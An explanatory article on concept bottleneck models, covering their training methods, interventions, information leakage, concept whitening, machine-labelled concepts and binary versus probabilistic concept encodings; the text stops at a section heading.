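# How concept bottleneck models represent concepts: binary values, embeddings and the drift of concept meaning

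## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties that people have names for, which the field calls concepts, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. For example, a bird classifier might take a photograph, predict "black wings" and "medium-sized", and then predict the species from those concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses these two properties as examples of concepts. Someone who doubts the predicted species can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and have the model compute the species again.

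An ordinary neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each a list of numbers computed from the list before it. Nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in the hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output. Researchers can search a trained network for concepts with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as "black wings" from a hidden layer. The builder of a concept bottleneck model instead chooses the concepts first and reserves one unit of a hidden layer (one number in the list) for each. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, compare this to the "localist" representations of early neural network research, in which one unit also stood for one thing.

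The idea is older than its name. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces it to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals by their attributes. Networks that go straight from input to answer soon became more accurate than those systems, and the approach fell out of favour until Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could include a concept layer with little loss of accuracy. The literature has grown quickly since. Of the papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), two date from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than four-fifths of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

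### The two parts

Write x for the input (the pixels of a photograph), y for the correct answer (the species) and c for the true concepts, a list of k zeros and ones in which 1 means that the concept is present. The concept encoder, g, turns the input into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor, f, turns those into a predicted answer, so that the whole model computes

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The hat marks a prediction as opposed to a true value. The hidden layer that holds ĉ is the concept layer, or bottleneck. In the simplest version, each concept is a single number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the concept is present. Some later models use a vector for each concept instead.

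In the formula, f never receives x, so everything the model uses to predict the species has to pass through the concept layer. A network could instead predict the concepts and the species side by side from the same hidden layer. Its concept predictions may be excellent, but changing one of them would not change the predicted species, because the species is not computed from the concepts.

Koh and colleagues showed that an existing network can be converted simply by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding a term to the training objective that encourages each unit to match its concept. Every training example must have concept labels as well as the answer. Once trained, the model needs only the photograph.

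### Three ways of training

Training adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A concept bottleneck model has two losses: a concept loss L_c, which compares ĉ with c, and a task loss L_y, which compares ŷ with y. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways, which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write compactly:

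- Independent training: g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true concepts.
- Sequential training: g minimises L_c(g(x), c) as before. The builder then freezes it, and f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor learns from the finished encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training: g and f together minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concepts count against the task.

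As λ shrinks to zero, joint training becomes ordinary network training, with k unsupervised units in place of the concepts. It approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit.

Each training method has a drawback. Independent training fits the label predictor only to exact zeros and ones, but in use the predictor receives values such as 0.8 and 0.3, some of them wrong. Sequential training removes that mismatch, but Knab and colleagues point out that a user who wants to correct a concept may not know what number to enter, because they may not know what values the encoder normally produces. Joint training fits the two parts to each other most closely, but it also lets the task loss alter the encoder and change what the concept units represent, which causes much of the trouble described in later sections.

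### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value and then recomputes the answer. Male scarlet tanagers are red with black wings, while male summer tanagers are red all over. Suppose, for example, that a photograph shows a male scarlet tanager with glare on its wings, and the encoder outputs 0.2 for "black wings". Suppose also that the label predictor's score for "scarlet tanager" minus its score for "summer tanager" is 4 × (black wings) − 2. The difference is 4 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.2, so the model answers "summer tanager". If a birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black sets the concept to 1, the difference becomes +2 and the answer changes to "scarlet tanager", with no retraining.

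A user can give the model information about a concept without waiting for it to make a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga describes a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model has processed the image. It would be very hard to give the same hint by editing pixels.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show what causes what in the patient or bird. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Entering the true value for swelling can still make the predicted severity more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis, even if reducing a patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

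### The 2020 experiments

Koh and colleagues tested all three kinds of training on bird photographs and knee X-rays. The bird photographs came from a dataset usually called CUB, which many later papers also use. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

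The labels were noisy. Each came from a single non-expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another chose "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts. A female scarlet tanager is olive-yellow where the male is red, but she gets whatever colours most photographs of her species show. Since all birds of one species share one list of concepts, a label predictor trained independently gets at most 200 different inputs.

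The X-rays were 36,369 knee images from 4,172 patients in a long-running study of osteoarthritis. The task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee.

The table gives the errors on test images. For the X-rays, these are root mean square errors, which measure how far predictions typically miss, in grades for the task and in standardised units for the concepts. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from a linear probe.

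| Model | Species wrong (birds) | Grade error (X-rays) | Concepts wrong (birds) | Concept error (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 | 3.4% | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 | 3.4% | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 | 3.1% | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 | 9.3% | 0.680 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Radiologists use the same features to assign the grade, which makes this result less surprising. On the birds, the independent and sequential models had error rates about 6.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary network, and joint training closed most of the gap. Joint training did not lower concept accuracy, so concept accuracy alone does not show where the improvement came from.

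The absolute figures for birds may be too favorable, because the network may have seen some of the test images during pretraining. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which Koh and colleagues pretrained their network. Every model in the comparison had the same pretraining, so the overlap should affect the differences between them less.

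The study's main purpose was to test interventions, which the experimenters simulated by copying true values from the dataset instead of involving a radiologist or birdwatcher. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others with no corrections and best with all ten, as expected, because its label predictor was trained on true concepts. On the birds, the experimenters corrected whole groups of concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. These interventions also helped, and again they helped the independent model most. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird matches the standard description of its species.

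In one X-ray model, however, which was jointly trained with λ at 0.01, error rose slightly when the experimenters replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. Its label predictor had come to rely on something in the concept units other than the concepts. Koh and colleagues also chose 0.01 for their main bird model, so a λ that is safe on one task is not necessarily safe on another.

Koh and colleagues also tested the models on an altered dataset in which each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background is less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same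 protection.

### Information in bits

The X-ray model that got worse when given the truth is a case of concept units holding more than their concepts. Saying how much more requires a measure of information, and the standard one comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The entropy of an uncertain quantity Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Conditional entropy, H(Y | C), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once C is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines in its modern notation:

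I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

It is zero when C and Y are independent, and it comes out the same with C and Y exchanged.

With four equally likely species, the entropy of the species is 2 bits. If two of them have black wings, learning whether the wings are black leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the concept "black wings" carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the species.

Leakage is information in a concept's representation that the concept's true label does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage from inter-concept leakage, as do Parisini and colleagues. In task leakage, the extra information is about the final answer Y, so the representation Ĉ shares more information with Y than the true label C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept.

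In the four-species example, suppose the encoder outputs 0.95 for one black-winged species, 0.75 for the other, and 0.05 for the two species without black wings. Rounding these outputs to 0 or 1 gives a concept accuracy of 100%. But a label predictor that receives the unrounded number can identify each black-winged species. It cannot distinguish the two species without black wings, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in half of cases, or 0.5 bits on average. The representation therefore carries 1.5 bits of information about the species, while the true concept carries 1 bit, so half a bit has leaked.

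### What a builder has to decide

The formula f(g(x)) does not specify which concepts to use or how to represent them, so the model's builder must choose both. In practice, concept lists are often incomplete, meaning that even the true concept values would predict the label less well than the input does. For each concept, the label predictor can receive a strict 0 or 1, a probability, an unbounded score or a vector. This choice affects which distinctions reach the label predictor. A unit for "fruit" that can only be 0 or 1 cannot by itself distinguish an apple from a pear, but a vector might, even if the builder did not intend it to.

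Good accuracy does not show whether a trained concept's meaning still matches its name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model raises its score for the correct class, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

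## Placing the concept layer, choosing its concepts and checking that they suffice

Koh and colleagues turned a late layer of the network into the concept layer, which feeds only the label predictor. A builder can also place concepts in the middle of a network, or add them to a network that someone else has trained. These options need different amounts of data and computing, but they differ more importantly in what the concept layer feeds. If the rest of the network also receives other information, the concepts only partly explain its answer.

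### Aligning an intermediate layer

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) keep all the units of a layer and rotate its axes so that some of them line up with concepts. A layer with d units represents each image as a point in a d-dimensional space. In an ordinary network, images of airplanes may lie in roughly one direction from the origin, but that direction rarely matches the axis of a single unit. Unrelated concepts can also lie in nearly the same direction, which makes them look similar.

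The method has two steps. Whitening subtracts the average and then rescales the space so that every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. If the columns of Z hold the layer's values for n images, μ is their average and **1** is a column of n ones, the whitened values are

ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ**1**ᵀ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together.

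The second step is a rotation. Whitened data stay whitened after any rotation Q, because their covariance matrix is the identity I, and QᵀIQ = I. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to line up the axes with concepts. They collect example images of each concept and look for the axes q₁, …, q_k that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the example images of concept j),

while keeping all the axes at right angles. Images of airplanes then score as high as possible on the airplane axis, and images of beds on the bed axis.

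For example, suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. After centring, the average airplane image lies at (1.0, 0.6) and the average bird image at (0.6, 1.0), only 28 degrees apart. Whitening shrinks the direction (1, 1), in which the data vary a lot, by a factor of about 1.3 and stretches the direction (1, −1), in which they vary little, by about 2.2. This increases the angle between the two averages to 74 degrees. The best rotation leaves each of them about 8 degrees from its own axis.

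The example images can come from a separate dataset, so the main dataset needs no concept labels. The module replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that centres and rescales each unit but does not remove correlations between units. Chen and colleagues report that after this replacement, a trained network needs at most one more pass through the training data to match its original accuracy.

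A builder can place the module at any depth, which makes it useful for studying how a network develops a concept. In early layers, the "airplane" axis picks out white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, because those layers cannot yet represent anything as complex as an airplane. A user who knew only the axis's name would misread it. Later work found that whitening can also fail to separate concepts.

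A whitened layer passes all d values to the next layer, including those on axes without a concept, so it is not a bottleneck. Changing the value on the airplane axis leaves the others unchanged, and the network may still recognise the airplane from them.

### Adding concepts to a finished network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model starts from a trained network and leaves it frozen. The builder fits a small projection that turns the network's internal values into concept scores, and then a label predictor that receives only those scores. This takes little compute because the large network needs no further training. Builders usually insert the projection at the penultimate layer, according to *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026).

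A concept layer built from a trained network's image vectors can be accurate. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) starts from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors and places an image close to texts that describe it. The method searches CLIP's image vectors for recurring patterns, has a multimodal language model name them, and keeps a set of concepts from which it can rebuild the image vectors. It then represents each image vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts' text vectors and discards whatever the sum fails to reproduce. A linear predictor computes the answer from the rest. Across 11 image tasks, this reached an average accuracy of 86.97%, against 87.38% for a linear predictor with access to the full image vectors.

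High accuracy is weak evidence that a post-hoc layer has learned its concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the layer's trained weights with random numbers, so each "concept" was a meaningless weighted sum of the network's internal values. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, label predictors trained on these sums were nearly as accurate as those trained on the same number of named concepts.

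For example, suppose the frozen network holds two values, a₁ and a₂, and the random concepts are u = a₁ + 2a₂ and v = 3a₁ − a₂. The label predictor can recover a₁ = (u + 2v)/7 and a₂ = (3u − v)/7, then compute the answer as the original network did. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of units, but their values tend to vary in far fewer directions. If those values lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random weighted sums are generally enough to recover them all. The label predictor can then reproduce the original network's answer regardless of what the concepts mean.

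### Language models and driving systems

Researchers have put concept layers at several places in language models. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small modules to several layers of a pretrained language model. Each module turns its layer's values into a short list of concept scores. Summaries of these scores go to the final classifier but not to the next layer of the language model, which still receives its ordinary input. A user can therefore see what the classifier receives, but the language model's own computation is still hard to interpret.

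These concepts have no labels during training. A language model names them afterwards from the phrases that activate them most. To test whether the classifier uses the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues remove those that most support an answer and compare the effect with that of removing the same number at random. The test can show that the classifier relies on a concept, but the concept's name may still be wrong. The model is nearly as accurate as an unconstrained one on toxic comments, but it loses accuracy on fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones.

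In a text generator, concepts can enter at every stage. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) uses a concept vector z to rescale and shift the hidden values h of each block of the generator:

h̃ = (1 + s(z)) ⊙ h + b(z),

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one, and s and b are small trained networks. The hidden values h also carry the text written so far, so z steers the output without being its only source. *Chat-CBM* (2025) instead uses a frozen language model as the label predictor for images. The language model receives the predicted concepts in words, a shortlist of classes and some worked examples. It can also draw on what it already knows about the classes, which an ordinary linear predictor cannot do.

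The most prominent recent example is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. It sits in the middle of a planner, the network that decides where a car should go. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that CW-Net predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use them to choose the car's path. The researchers trained it on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, reports that its driving performance was within 1% of leading planners.

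The concepts helped people correct wrong guesses about the car. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. In another test, an emergency system stopped the car for a cyclist, but the safety driver assumed that the planner had done it. MIT News attributes this to a planner that was not properly configured to detect cyclists, while Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner did not use that information in its decisions. On both accounts, the driver had good reason to be more careful around cyclists afterwards.

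Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final part of the planner acts only on the concepts. This rules out an explanation made up after the decision, but the concept units could still hold more information than their names imply, as they did in Koh and colleagues' X-ray model.

### Who chooses and labels the concepts

Knab and colleagues distinguish choosing and defining concepts from detecting them in the data, two tasks that earlier work often conflated. Experts can do both, as in the X-ray study, but their time is expensive. Many builders now get the concepts from a language model, by asking it for properties that would help to identify each class, and detect them with an image-text model.

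Language models sometimes generate concepts that no image could show, such as the taste of food, an example given by Gong and colleagues. Text is an easier case because a language model can read the input directly. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and has language models rate how well each one fits a text.

Researchers call image models built this way "label-free", although a machine supplies their labels. CLIP scores how close the image's vector is to that of a phrase such as "black wings". Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, gives a yes or no and a box around the object. A builder can also ask a chat model that accepts images, such as LLaVA, whether the concept is present.

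*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares all three with existing concept labels on bird photographs (CUB), celebrity faces (CelebA) and computer-generated scenes of coloured objects (Shapes3d). In the table, precision is roughly the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true labels that it finds.

| Labelling model | Birds: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Generated scenes: precision / recall |
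|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

No labelling model is best on every dataset. Grounding DINO does very well on birds but poorly on generated scenes, even though a red cube seems easier to recognise than a bird's markings. This is probably because the generated scenes look unlike the photographs these models were trained on. A builder should therefore check machine labels against some human labels on the actual task, rather than rely on a result from another dataset. The labelling models in the study are also fairly small, and it is unclear whether larger ones would do better.

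A model with poor concepts could still answer well. On the generated scenes, a model trained with CLIP's scores reached 0.96 out of 1 for its answers, against 0.99 for a model trained on true concept labels. Its concepts scored 0.31, against 0.99 for the other model. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing should give about 0.5. That makes 0.31 hard to interpret literally, but the gap in concept scores is very large.

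The kind of error in the labels matters as well as the number of errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that wrong labels pull the projection away from the true concept in proportion to the average of (c̃ − c) × a, where c̃ is the machine's label, c is the true label and a stands for the frozen network's internal values. Errors unrelated to the image's content tend to cancel out. But if the labelling model labels images "boat" whenever they contain water, the errors correlate with particular internal values, and the projection learns to detect water.

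They tested this on generated images of single objects, with 36 classes and known concepts. After they flipped a quarter of the true concept labels at random, the projection still got 98% of concepts right, compared with 56% when it used CLIP's labels. The label predictors trained on these concepts were nearly perfect in both cases. The researchers then replaced each trained predictor with the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts. Accuracy stayed at 98% with the random errors but fell to 54% with CLIP's labels. With Grounding DINO's labels it fell to 4%, barely above chance, even though 85% of the concepts were right. Grounding DINO seldom detected concepts that were present, but a model can get most concepts right by predicting "absent" if most of them are absent from most images.

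Human labels from another dataset can fail too. A projection trained on abstract patterns got 98% of concepts right on those patterns but 77% on the task's images. To test for this problem without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. In their experiments, the easier the sets were to tell apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

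A builder can also combine expert and machine labels. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label as little as 1% of the images. A Gaussian process, which predicts a value from nearby examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then spreads those labels to images with similar vectors in the image-text model. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those based on machine labels alone. The method uses the image-text model to identify similar images, which seems to be an easier task for the model than detecting whether a particular concept is present. The uncertainty estimates also help a builder choose which concepts an expert should label next.

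Concepts can also come from what a network has already learned. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) extracts patterns from a frozen network, names them, labels a subset of images for each name, and trains a new concept layer on those labels. It does not use the extracted units themselves as the concept layer because it is hard to confirm that a unit means what its name suggests. This adds a labelling step, but the labels let the builder measure concept accuracy.

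### Checking the concepts before training

Even perfect labels are not enough if the concepts leave out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts do not cover. During training, the model may learn to encode information about the spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would unknowingly erase this information.

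A builder can look for this problem before training the concept encoder. The check is to fit label predictors directly on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one and moving to more flexible ones, and to record the best accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. No image is involved. The result estimates the ceiling for a model that passes on only the concepts' true values. In theory the ceiling is

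Σ_c p(c) · max_y p(y | c),

which means choosing the most common answer for each combination of concepts. In the earlier example with four equally likely species, "black wings" always leaves two candidates, so the ceiling is 50%.

It is important to try more than a linear predictor, because a low score can have two causes. Suppose that there are two binary concepts and that the answer is 1 when exactly one of them is present. This is the XOR function. The two concepts determine the answer completely, but a linear predictor, which answers 1 when w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is above zero, would have to satisfy four conditions:

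- neither concept present: b ≤ 0
- only the first: w₁ + b > 0
- only the second: w₂ + b > 0
- both: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. A linear predictor can get at most 3 of the 4 cases right, for instance by answering 1 whenever c₁ + c₂ is above 0.5. A predictor that can also multiply the concepts gets all four right with c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. With only the first concept, no predictor could do better than 2 of 4 when the cases are equally common.

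A jointly trained model can get around the limit of a linear predictor by distorting its concept values. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the encoder outputs (0, 0) for neither concept, (1, 0.4) for only the first, (0.4, 1) for only the second and (0.6, 0.6) for both. Every value rounds to the correct concept label, so concept accuracy is 100%. The sums are 0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2, so a linear predictor that answers 1 when the sum is above 1.3 is always right. But if a user enters the true concepts, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the predictor is right in only one of the four cases.

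Parisini and colleagues measured both problems in the 2026 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of their study. They removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets: CUB, HAM10K (skin lesion images) and three artificial ones. For the artificial datasets, they also changed the task so that the label was no longer a linear function of the concepts, but still fitted a linear predictor. The table gives the accuracy of label predictors trained on true concepts.

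| Dataset | All concepts | Some concepts removed | Linear predictor on a non-linear task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 1.000 | 0.836 | – |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.999 | 0.840 | – |
| TabularToy (artificial table) | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.687 |
| dSprites (artificial images) | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| 3dshapes (artificial images) | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.859 |

The majority vote within each species probably contributes a lot to the perfect score on CUB, since a list of concepts unique to one species identifies that species. A dataset with separate labels for each photograph would be a harder test.

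They then trained complete models with a low, medium or high weight λ on the concepts. Leakage was higher with the incomplete concepts in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and weight, and higher with the unsuitable linear predictor in 7 of 9. A high weight on the concepts was generally not enough to prevent the extra leakage, so the check is worth doing early.

A complete set of concepts can pass the check and still leak if λ is too low. The check also needs true labels, because with machine labels it measures how well the machine's output predicts the answer. The random projections above did that nearly as well as named concepts.

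### When the check fails

If a linear predictor is not accurate enough but a more flexible one is, the concepts are sufficient and the builder can use the flexible predictor. Its reasoning is harder to follow, however, because a concept no longer has one fixed weight for each answer. The builder can instead keep the linear predictor and add combinations of concepts as inputs, such as "both concepts present" in the XOR example. This is easy to read as long as the combinations are few.

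If no predictor does well, the most direct remedy is to add concepts. A builder can look for classes that share the same concept list and ask an expert what distinguishes them. Without "black wings", for instance, male scarlet and summer tanagers might both be described only as "red". *AnyBottle* (2026) automates a similar search. It trains an unrestricted predictor on the same frozen network and finds where the concept model's predictions differ from that predictor's. In each round it adds the concept that best explains the current failures. The final model can use a few concepts for an easy input and more for a hard one. But the candidate concepts come from an unsupervised pool, so someone still has to establish what each one means.

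If no more concept labels are available, the builder can accept lower accuracy and pass only binary concepts to the label predictor, which keeps the missing information out. Alternatively, the model can carry that information in concept vectors or in a side channel of unlabelled units, but the label predictor may then rely on it more than on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues take the stricter view that if even the most flexible predictors fall short and no further concepts are available, the builder should conclude that the dataset does not suit a concept-based model.

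## Representing a concept by one number: binary value, probability or logit

For each concept, a typical encoder first computes an unbounded number a, the logit. A sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability,

p = σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)),

and a threshold at 0.5 turns the probability into 0 or 1. The label predictor can receive any of the three. A concept passed on as exactly 0 or 1 is called hard, and one passed on as a probability is called soft. If the logit for "black wings" is 2, for example, the probability is 0.88 and the hard value is 1.

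### What each encoding lets through

With k hard concepts, the label predictor can distinguish at most 2^k cases, so the layer passes on at most k bits. A single probability, stored as a standard 32-bit float, can take about a billion values between 0 and 1. One soft concept could in principle identify each of the 200 bird species in CUB, while a hard layer would need at least eight concepts (2⁸ = 256). But CUB models have 112 concepts, so the limit of 2^k barely restricts them.

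A logit and its probability hold the same information, because either can be computed from the other, but they differ in how easily a label predictor can use it. Logits of 5 and 8 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, so a difference of 3 shrinks to 0.006, and a linear predictor would need a very large weight to exploit it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured a similar effect on artificial data with three concepts. A label predictor trained on the true concepts was 74.5% accurate. Accuracy was 95.9% with the encoder's unbounded scores, which carried extra information. Passing the scores through a sigmoid made that information harder to use but did not remove it, and accuracy was 89.5%.

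Logits also complicate interventions. A user can enter a probability of 1 for a concept that is present, but the matching logit would be infinite. The usual workaround, which goes back to Koh and colleagues, is to enter the 95th percentile of the concept's logits for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent" (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*). This can go wrong for rare concepts. If only 3% of images show a concept, the 95th percentile is probably the logit of an image without it.

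### Training a layer that contains a threshold

Training relies on gradients, which describe how the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. If a threshold turns a concept's probability into a hard 0 or 1, the encoder gets no useful gradient from the task loss through that threshold. Moving the probability from 0.70 to 0.71 leaves the hard value at 1, so the derivative is zero. At 0.5 the value jumps, so the derivative is undefined.

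Independent training avoids the problem, because it fits the two parts separately and the encoder's hard values come in only when the model is in use. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train their hard models this way, but they sample the concepts instead of applying a fixed threshold. A probability of 0.8 becomes a 1 in about 80% of draws. The model draws 200 lists of concepts for each input and averages the resulting answers, which approximates

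p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x).

Suppose a concept has a predicted probability of 0.8, and the label predictor gives a species a probability of 0.9 when the concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This result still depends on the 0.8, but the label predictor only receives a 0 or a 1, so it cannot learn to treat 0.8 and 0.7 as codes for different species.

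Joint training with binary concepts needs a substitute for the missing gradient. The straight-through method passes on a 0 or 1 when computing the answer, but uses the derivative of a smooth function when adjusting the weights. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses a random version of this method, with a smooth function that becomes more like a step as training goes on. The substitute gradient is only approximate, and it lets the task loss alter the encoder again, so training again rewards leakage.

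Havasi and colleagues use another method, called REINFORCE, for binary units that have no labels. It samples values z for these units and makes a sample more likely in proportion to how well the label predictor did with it:

∇ E[p(y | c, z)] = E[p(y | c, z) ∇ log p(z | x)].

This gradient is correct on average, and Havasi and colleagues found that it works well when there are few such units.

### The digit-parity experiment

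In sequential training, the task loss never reaches the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether the encoder's outputs still contain information about the task beyond the concepts. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, and the two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore 0 for every image. These values carry no information, so a label predictor that receives them can only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

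The encoder was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a sigmoid on each output. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it on the concept labels alone, froze it, and then trained a second network of the same design to predict parity from the two probabilities. The second network classified 69% of the test images correctly.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version in which the missing digits were 3 and 4. The soft model, which uses probabilities, reached 67.3% accuracy, and the hard model, which thresholds them, reached 50.5%. With the missing digits put back, the soft model reached 64.2% and the hard model 59.6%. The hard model's result is almost exactly the 60% that the concepts should allow, since about a fifth of the images show a 3 or a 4 and guessing gets half of the others right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5).

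The cause is that a probability reflects distance from the decision boundary. A concept unit computes a = w·h + b, where h is the last hidden layer. The boundary between "absent" and "present" lies where a = 0, and an image's signed distance from it is a/‖w‖, so

p = σ(‖w‖ × distance).

Every image in the experiment lies on the "absent" side, but at a different distance. This distance largely follows the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. It can't be a learned resemblance to a 4, because the encoder had no 4s to learn from. The outputs for "is 4" and "is 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the first principal component. A predictor that received only this component got parity right 86% of the time, so each concept output was imperfectly passing on information useful for the task.

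A useful concept prediction doesn't prove that the concept is relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model in which the predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a strong sign of Parkinson's disease, even though the tremors themselves might have little correlation with the disease in the data.

### Random concepts

Because "is 4" and "is 5" are still related to digits, Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no meaning. They gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted pixel values, and counted the concept as present if the sum fell below a random cut-off. The task was again parity, this time with images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the hard column for label predictors that received the concepts' true binary values and the soft column for those that received an encoder's probabilities.

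| Random concepts | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A network given all the pixels reached 99%, and the soft concepts gradually approach that figure as their number grows. The hard concepts level off near 78%, perhaps partly because of the design. All the weights are positive, so every concept roughly measures the amount of ink in the image, and the later ones add little to the first few.

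*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a theoretical result about concept scores computed from a pretrained network's image vectors. If a linear predictor can separate the classes using d-dimensional vectors, then on the order of d random concepts are enough to keep the classes separable, with high probability. This is consistent with the result of Schmalwasser and colleagues, whose random concepts were nearly as accurate as named ones. As a remedy, the paper splits the decision among m smaller concept layers arranged in a tree. Each layer needs its own random concepts, so the model needs m times as many in total.

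### Whether hard concepts can leak

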